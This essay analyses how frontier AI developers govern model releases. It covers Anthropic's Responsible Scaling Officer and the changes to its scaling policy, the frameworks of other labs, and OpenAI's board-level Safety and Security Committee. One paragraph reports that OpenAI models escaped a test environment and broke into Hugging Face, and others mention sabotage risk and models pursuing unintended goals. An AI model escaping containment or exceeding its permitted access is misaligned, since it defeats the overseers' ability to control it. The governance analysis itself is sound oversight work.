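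### Budget, staff and information

An officer without staff has to rely on the product team's tests. A small budget can therefore weaken a veto without anyone breaking a rule, and the cut can look like ordinary saving. Article 38 requires the resources "necessary" for the job, but management usually decides what is necessary. If the board approves the budget, as in the Basel principles, the officer has a chance to object. She could also have the right to hire outside testers when her own staff are too busy. The same staffing question applies to a board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

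At Anthropic, the RSO oversees the policy's implementation, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". He is therefore partly responsible for his own support, but the policy doesn't specify a budget or number of staff for him.

A right to information is easiest to undermine through timing. A product team can comply by sending the officer four thousand pages the evening before launch, or by answering only what she asked when she didn't know what to ask. The Qualified Person has a practical advantage, because a manufacturer that withholds a batch's records cannot expect her to certify it. An AI company could similarly start the officer's review period only when she confirms that she has everything she needs, which would give the team a reason to send the evidence early.

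Anthropic also promises to share final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which gives many people who might know better a chance to spot a misleading report. Until July 2026, it promised these reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted version. The company explained that, as it grew, some material was too sensitive to share so widely. That is plausible, but fewer people can now check the full text.

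### Reporting a breach

A protected reporting channel lets an engineer tell the officer what a manager has left out. It can also expose an officer who is failing at her job, if complaints also reach someone else.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to notify the RSO anonymously if they thought the company was breaking its safety framework. According to AIWI, reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. AIWI also says that the channel covered only breaches of the framework, and that Anthropic had separate, unpublished policies for other violations of law. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an expanded reporting policy with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

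Under the July 2026 policy, staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't work under him. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed problems, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

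When a report concerns the RSO, the new rule requires at least one recipient to be a board member. This may change little, because Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so sending the report to her would satisfy both the old rule and the new one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, and a complaint that the RSO approved a risk report too easily is also a complaint about him, because he approved it too. A safer rule would send such complaints to a director outside management, preferably one the trust elected.

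The quarterly updates make reports harder to suppress, because even rejected ones reach the directors. They don't guarantee a fair investigation, because the company investigates itself. An anonymous engineer may also be easy to identify if only four people knew about the test. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the company's safety decisions were right.

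A company can also discourage complaints by contract. A person who signs a non-disparagement clause agrees not to criticise the company, often in exchange for severance pay. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees had to sign such a clause or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these obligations.

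Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave them free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This matters as much for the RSO as for junior staff, because an RSO who loses an argument inside the company can still threaten to resign and explain why.

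The promise covers criticism but does not lift duties of confidentiality, so a former employee might be free to call a release reckless but unable to reveal the test result that would prove it. It also does not mention contractors or outside testers. Anthropic calls the whole framework voluntary and can amend it with the board's approval, though whistleblower statutes may separately protect some people.

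### Personal liability

An officer who might lose her licence or go to prison has a strong reason to refuse a doubtful release, and it is one her boss will understand. EU countries may temporarily suspend a Qualified Person once they open proceedings against her for failing in her duties. In Britain, a 2013 law allows up to seven years in prison for senior bankers whose reckless decisions cause their bank to fail.

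Liability works badly if it falls on someone without the power to prevent the harm. EU data protection regulators state in their guidance that data protection officers are not personally responsible for their organisation's breaches of the GDPR, which makes sense because these officers can only advise. If an AI company's chief executive could override the safety officer but leave her liable, he could use her as a scapegoat. When he overrides her, the liability should pass to him in writing.

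Personal liability may lead even an officer with a full veto to protect herself. She could demand excessive paperwork, or refuse useful releases because nobody will prosecute her for a delay. Capable people may also decline the job. These risks are smaller for a Qualified Person, because she certifies a batch against a specification that regulators have already approved. The officer at a frontier developer often has to judge a danger that nobody has measured before, and punishing her for an honest mistake would be unfair. Liability for concealing evidence or knowingly signing a false statement would be easier to justify. Anthropic's policy contains no provision on the RSO's personal liability.

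### Insider or outsider

The main argument for an insider is that she knows which tests the engineers distrust and whom to ask about them. She may hear about a problem months before the launch, when it is still easy to fix. Colleagues may also accept a refusal more readily from someone who understands their work. If she is a founder, she may be too powerful to push aside.

An insider also has more to lose, because her friends may have spent a year on the product and her career and shares depend on the company. If she has a second job there, she may be judging her own work. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two firms that processed data on its behalf, and so had to supervise his own decisions. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and, by AIWI's account, also its RSO. The Basel principles discourage banks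 from combining similar posts. His scientific knowledge presumably makes him better at judging the models, but he may also have helped shape the research that produced them.

An outsider can refuse approval without ending her career, and the public has more reason to believe her when she grants it. Anthropic applies much of this reasoning to the outsiders who review its risk reports. They must have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic ties to its staff, and Anthropic avoids teams that get all their income from it and similar companies. Its own RSO could not meet those conditions. But an outsider sees only what the company shows her, may misunderstand it, and may soften her objections if she wants the company to renew her contract.

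The law doesn't settle whether a safety officer should be an employee or an outsider. A data protection officer may be an employee or a contractor under the GDPR, while the Basel chief risk officer is a senior manager of the bank. The better choice depends on how much knowledge the company would lose in exchange for independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider has a 63% chance of hearing about a danger and recognising it, and would then use her veto in 60% of cases. An outsider who would use it in 90% of cases does better only if her chance of hearing about the danger and recognising it is above 42%, or two-thirds of the insider's. An outsider with an office in the building and access to the test results might reach that threshold, but one who receives a summary a week before the launch probably would not.

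A company could also split the job between an insider who holds the veto and an outsider with the same access, who would tell the board whenever she would have used the veto and the insider had not. The board would then hear about a doubtful approval even if the insider had been too frightened or too optimistic to object.

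## Safety officers and executive councils at AI companies

At the largest AI developers, managers usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release, although OpenAI also has a board committee that can halt a release. Anthropic gives a named safety officer a larger part in the decision than Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon does, but Anthropic's published policy leaves open whether the officer can stop a release the chief executive wants.

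### The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has six duties under version 3.4 of the company's safety framework, in force since July 2026. The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for implementing the framework and handles reports that someone has broken it. The RSO also proposes changes to the framework and makes judgement calls when its meaning is unclear.

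The power to interpret the policy matters because most of its thresholds are described in words. For instance, a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. There is no yes-or-no test for this. Anthropic has to extend its existing weapons safeguards to more kinds of use if the RSO concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but can leave them as they are if he concludes that it hasn't.

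The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves "relevant" decisions about development and deployment, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant." Depending on how an RSO interprets the word, they could insist on approving every significant release or see only a few.

### The path of a risk report

For each danger in a risk report, Anthropic's experts describe what the models can do, what safeguards the company has in place and how much risk remains. They then give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If they think a model poses a significant risk, they must say so, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

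The drafters may use their colleagues' criticism to improve the report, but the policy doesn't require them to answer each point. The chief executive and the RSO also see the criticism, which makes it harder to hide an objection.

Once the two approve the report, they must promptly notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust and pass on the internal criticism. The policy doesn't require them to pass on outsiders' comments.

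Anthropic can release a new model before a full report covers it. Each report covers the models in public use on a particular date, up to 30 days before publication, so customers may have been using a model for months before it appears in one. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't specify who approves that analysis. If the company starts using a risky new model internally between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

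An RSO who wanted to block a launch would normally rely on his general duty to approve deployment decisions, because refusing to approve a risk report would often come too late.

### When the case for release rests on rivals

Suppose five companies sell models that could each help terrorists build a weapon, and together these models add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorists can use another, so the chance hardly falls. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing, even though the whole percentage point would disappear if all five withdrew theirs. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis".

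The company must disclose more if it judges the industry-wide risk from models like its own to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, how the comparison affected its conclusion, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is the only step in the approval path where people outside management have a written power to refuse.

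However, the chief executive and the RSO first decide whether the rule applies, and Anthropic doesn't define "a major role." They could treat rivals as one consideration among several, or conclude that the industry-wide risk isn't high, and approve the report themselves. A director who disagreed would learn of their decision only from the notice that follows the approval.

The board could also remove the trust's right of approval without the trust's consent, because it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees' main protection is their power to replace most of the directors.

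### Whether joint approval is a veto

The wording suggests that the chief executive and the RSO must both agree, which would give each of them a veto. Anthropic sends them the report "for final review and approval", and there would be little reason to name both if either could approve it alone.

A dangerous release is much less likely to go ahead if it needs both approvals rather than only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two approvers judge independently and each would refuse a dangerous release 60% of the time. If both must approve, the release goes ahead 16% of the time, when both miss the danger, compared with 64% if either can approve alone. Real approvers influence each other, especially when one is the other's boss, so the actual difference would be smaller.

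But Anthropic's policy contains no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The chief executive could accept the RSO's refusal, take the dispute to the board, or insist on having the last word. He might also be able to replace the RSO, since the policy doesn't disclose who appoints one. The RSO could respond that he has the authority to interpret the policy and reads it as requiring both approvals. This would be a good argument, but a hired RSO might be making it to someone who can fire him.

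The directors might not hear about such a dispute. The duty to inform the board and the trust begins only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved a report, so a refusal doesn't trigger it. The trust does receive regular briefings on risk analyses, and the RSO could presumably contact a director himself. Anthropic could easily fix this by requiring the RSO to report any refusal to the board within a few days.

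A refusal would also have less effect on models already in use. A new launch should wait if the RSO refuses to approve it, but if the RSO refuses to approve a periodic report, the models it covers stay on the market. The company would eventually miss its six-month deadline for publishing a report, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous model.

On the most plausible reading, the RSO can veto new releases, but the chief executive could contest the veto. Jared Kaplan, if he still holds the job, could probably enforce a refusal because he is a founder. A less powerful successor would need a clearer rule to do the same.

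### How the standard has changed

A company can weaken a safety officer's veto, even a secure one, by changing the standard the officer applies. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. A new version can take effect the day it is published.

Because the RSO can propose changes to the policy, he helps write the rules he enforces. He can use this power to fix a bad rule quickly or to relax an inconvenient one, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which he is doing. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months. The company said the shorter limit had led to rushed testing, which is believable, but the change also made a repeat of the breach less likely.

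In May 2025, Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). That month it also narrowed the range of attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to that danger.

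The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. Until then, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could cite the rule and refuse if a required safeguard wasn't ready.

That commitment always had exceptions. GovAI notes that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version added a much broader exception, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic said it would press the US government to act.

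Version 3.0 brought this exception into the main text. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises, for example, to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. But GovAI points out that security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

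Anthropic has made two promises to delay a highly capable model that also depend on competitors. It defines such a model as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that marks a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company will delay such a model while the company has a clear lead. It will also delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would wait until its own protections were at least as good.

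Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every rival would be careful. Both promises also require "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could adopt them at a similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so.

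In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. An RSO can use that freedom if the chief executive agrees, but an obligation to pause would help the RSO more if they disagree.

The change also removed a rule that Anthropic's models were getting close to triggering. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the danger from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

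Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that its policy didn't require one. GovAI also expects Anthropic's risk reports to contain some of the same analysis. The public therefore still gets some of the information, but the RSO has lost a rule he could have cited when the next model arrived.

### The dispute over version 3.0

The main argument for the change is what Anthropic calls a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one company paused alone. Anthropic also argues that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

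Some protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its future requirements loose enough to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The old policy also relied on clear evidence, which proved hard to get. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which worried the company but did not show that the danger was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to convince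 others.

According to GovAI's account of the company's reasoning, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An RSO who has to decide what the thresholds mean would feel that pressure directly, and may find it easier to declare that a model has crossed one if the consequences are less severe.

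GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt the reaction would be as strong if Anthropic admitted to a high risk in a report while defending the release.

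A pause might also have helped solve the collective action problem. If a leading developer gave up revenue because it considered its model too dangerous, governments would have more reason to believe the warning. Williams and Freund argue that a company should also press harder for regulation if it thinks only coordinated action will work, although they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

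They suggest several promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as requiring board approval for models above a certain capability or setting minimum staffing for its safety goals. Neither would have put the company far behind in a race.

On balance, though, GovAI's analysts came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

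The collective action argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that stopped for two years might well lose its influence, but one that held a release for three weeks while its directors considered the RSO's objection probably wouldn't. Anthropic could have dropped the open-ended commitment and still made an unconditional promise to delay a release briefly whenever the RSO objected.

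The new policy also makes it harder for the RSO to justify a refusal. Previously he could refuse because a required safeguard was missing, which is largely a question of fact. Now, for dangers beyond the protections that Anthropic still guarantees, he has to argue that the remaining risk outweighs the benefits, and the chief executive can disagree in good faith.

### Who decides at other developers

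The release decision also stays inside the company under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The table compares these frameworks with Anthropic's policy.

| Company | Who decides | Who can object | Who can override | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
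| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO together | Staff who criticise the draft risk report | No rule if the two disagree; board and trust must approve some reports | RSO approves relevant development decisions; risk reports cover the riskiest internal models |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Escalation procedures, with no final authority named | Approval needed only for high-risk uses of models that reach its AI research or misalignment thresholds |
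| Microsoft | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff, through internal reporting channels | No override rule; the board has oversight | Testing and the duty to pause cover development; no separate approval for internal use |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director of Alignment and Risk decide | The director and reviewers from several fields | Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director | Regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities where appropriate |
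| Amazon | Senior leadership | The testing team, by reporting a crossed threshold | No override rule | Testing during training, but the release rules concern deployment |

Google DeepMind appears to use a committee. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves the laboratory's model releases, so this forum is presumably the "appropriate governance function" in the framework. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior managers from Google and board members from its parent company, Alphabet, works alongside the launch forums. A committee can draw on more expertise than one officer, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives a safety specialist's objection. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin" and objects to the reliance on internal judgement.

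Google DeepMind also lets its approvers consider rivals as part of an ordinary decision about misuse. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, they may conclude that a new release adds little risk. Anthropic might need approval from its board and the trust to rely on the same argument. Google DeepMind's approvers do not have to approve staff use of a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

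At Microsoft, the decision to release a model belongs to executives responsible for AI governance, who may have more distance from the product than a head of development would. They receive a recommendation based on claims that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model safely. They must also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do. If nobody recommended a release, the executives would formally have nothing to approve. But they can delegate the decision, and Microsoft's framework doesn't limit how junior the person making it can be.

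Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk looks most like a safety officer. The director is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and writing the reports that accompany releases. One passage of the framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director to approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. On either reading, the director cannot block a model that the Chief AI Officer wants to release. The director also depends on that officer for staff, money and computing power.

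When an Amazon model crosses a danger threshold, the testing team must tell the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, as well as the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers, who are outside the development team. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". Amazon's framework doesn't specify which leaders take part, so they may include the head of the team that built the model.

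METR reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that xAI's earlier policy had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. xAI (2026) has since issued a new framework, effective 30 June, which addresses risks from development as well as deployment and release.

GovAI's analysts had feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Meta published its revised framework about six weeks after Anthropic's version 3.0 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). In its previous framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The revised instruction for such models is to "develop with mitigations".

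Although Meta relaxed its rules, its new framework lets it continue developing a critical-risk model only if the danger is within acceptable levels. Meta also expanded its definition of a dangerous model from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to one that could "substantially contribute" to it, which should cover more models. Microsoft, which revised its framework in the same month as Anthropic, retained its commitment to pause when its safeguards fall short.

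## OpenAI's board committee with power over releases

A manager decides whether to release a model at OpenAI, as at its main rivals, but at OpenAI a committee outside management can stop the release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee's chair has no vote on the company's own board. None of the developers discussed so far gives people outside management such broad power.

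### From a test result to a release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study.

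A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. The model in the example would be High, so OpenAI could not release it until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

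The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, but it also allows a launch before the SAG has formed a view.

The SAG's members have little protection. The chief executive or a designee appoints them for one-year terms, so he can remove an inconvenient member by not reappointing them. He also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. However, OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. If the chief executive rejected the group's advice, there would be a record of it inside the company.

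The SSC can review the chief executive's decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive has rejected the SAG's advice. An automatic notice would take almost no effort and would direct the committee to the cases most likely to need review.

The chief executive can also relax the safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a similar argument plays a major role in a decision, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require such approval.

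### Two frameworks and an agreement

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It doesn't specify who approves a release, and refers to the older framework for details. It adds the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, as another overseer. The document doesn't explain what that board could do if it disagreed with the chief executive.

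Neither framework mentions the SSC's power to halt a release. That power appears in OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Agreement with California, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on the danger? | SAG | SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" | Not covered |
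| Who approves a release? | Chief executive or a designee | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | SSC has an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters |
| Who can stop it? | The board can reverse a decision | No stop power specified; the Irish board has oversight in the EU | SSC |
| Who controls changes to the rules? | Chief executive or a designee, after the SAG's recommendation | OpenAI's lawyers run the process; the SSC and Irish board see material updates | The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority |

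Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the AI policy group Encode, calls the newer framework "watered-down". OpenAI could face penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework, but that framework omits some of the older one's promises, including halting development of Critical models and making the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

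The two frameworks differ less on who decides than critics suggest, because the newer one refers to the older one's rules. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI may find it easier to abandon a promise that appears only in the older document.

The older framework also needs updating, since it predates the company's restructuring and OpenAI had expected to update it again before any model reached a Critical threshold. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time, and the campaigners noted that the company still hadn't updated the framework.

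### How the committee became independent

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of four directors on the committee. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman's membership meant he was helping to supervise his own decisions.

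In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendation that the committee become independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee's authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. But the committee was to exercise its oversight "along with the full board", which left unclear whether its four members could act alone.

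### The agreement with California

A year later OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. California's attorney general agreed not to object in return for the commitments in the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so profit is no longer a legitimate reason to release a model whose safety is in doubt. A director could still argue that OpenAI serves humanity by earning the revenue it needs to stay ahead of less careful companies, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that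 argument was sincere.

Under paragraph 9, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit and is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to establish this right, and the attorney general must receive a copy. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

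According to paragraph 11, the SSC itself can require safeguards, "up to and including" halting a release, even if the company's thresholds would allow the release. So if Altman raised a threshold in the Preparedness Framework after hearing the SAG's advice, the committee could still halt the release of a model that passed under the new threshold.

It is unclear what happens if the committee does nothing. An approval right suggests that a release has to wait for the committee's consent, whereas a power to halt suggests that the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. The committee has four members, so a two-two split could either block a release or let it proceed. The contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority might settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published either. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien,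 2025), Kolter described the committee as able to "request delays", which sounds weaker than requiring them. He later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, so the company seems to have complied.

The agreement doesn't specify whether the foundation's full board could overrule the committee, or who can remove its members. The foundation has to warn the attorney general about material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing a member who opposes a release might not count as one.

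Investors have less influence over the committee than they would at an ordinary company. As long as the foundation keeps a special class of shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, so investors can't vote in a board that promises faster releases. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI might sell shares to the public in 2027. The campaigners want the company to confirm that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract would remain in force after the sale.

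### What counts as safety and security

The SSC's approval right covers only "safety and security", which the agreement doesn't define. Kolter reads the phrase broadly. He told O'Brien that it includes chatbots' effects on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". His reading matters while he is chair, but a future chair or the company's lawyers could take a narrower view.

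Many business decisions other than releases affect safety. OpenAI might cut the team that monitors its models, give an unreleased model access to the internet, or sell its technology to the military. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could disclose the relevant wording of the SSC's contract without revealing anything about its models.

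The most important uncertainty is whether the committee's power to halt covers training and internal testing. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, but halting a release is the strongest measure paragraph 11 mentions. Whether the committee can stop a training run probably depends on the unpublished contract. An unreleased model can still do damage, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The campaigners don't know whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in.

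### Directors on both boards

Most of the people who supervise the company for the nonprofit also help to run it. By November 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign assessment of the company's first year under the agreement. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still directors, they are among the nine. If they also remain on the SSC, they outnumber its two members who sit only on the nonprofit board.

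The overlap has some advantages, since directors on both boards hear about the company's plans early and the mission-only rule gives them the same duty on safety in both roles. But their duties can diverge when they have to decide whether something is a safety issue, because as company directors they can consider profits once they decide that it isn't. OpenAI must train them annually on their duties to each board, but the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver that training.

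Some directors also have financial ties to OpenAI's suppliers or customers. The *Report Card* cites trial documents showing that D'Angelo owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. This doesn't show that the investment influenced his judgement on safety. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that their companies are significant OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

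The foundation also held about $140 billion of OpenAI equity at the end of 2025, along with rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a blocked release lowered the value of that equity by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.4 billion on paper, more than 30 times what it gave in grants in 2025. Even if directors don't weigh this loss as shareholders would, they might persuade themselves that it harms the mission, because the foundation would have less to give away.

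### The second nonprofit-only director

Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year from its restructuring in late October 2025 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The appointment appears to meet the requirement, and the *Report Card* accepts that it does. But paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the company. That would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards from nine to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine.

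Christiano has technical knowledge the committee could use. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as their developers intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. In that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything else that concerns OpenAI.

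In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that humans could soon lose control of AI, with catastrophic and irreversible results. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by results they can verify.

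The *Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record. The foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both could be true, and either way the committee now has a member who understands the technology and has put his doubts in writing. He can't stop a release alone unless the committee's rules require unanimity.

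### Part-time members and their staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

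OpenAI can reply that the committee doesn't need to duplicate the company's work. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it meets regularly with the safety and security teams. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners found this troubling because he overlooked the nonprofit's duty to supervise the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

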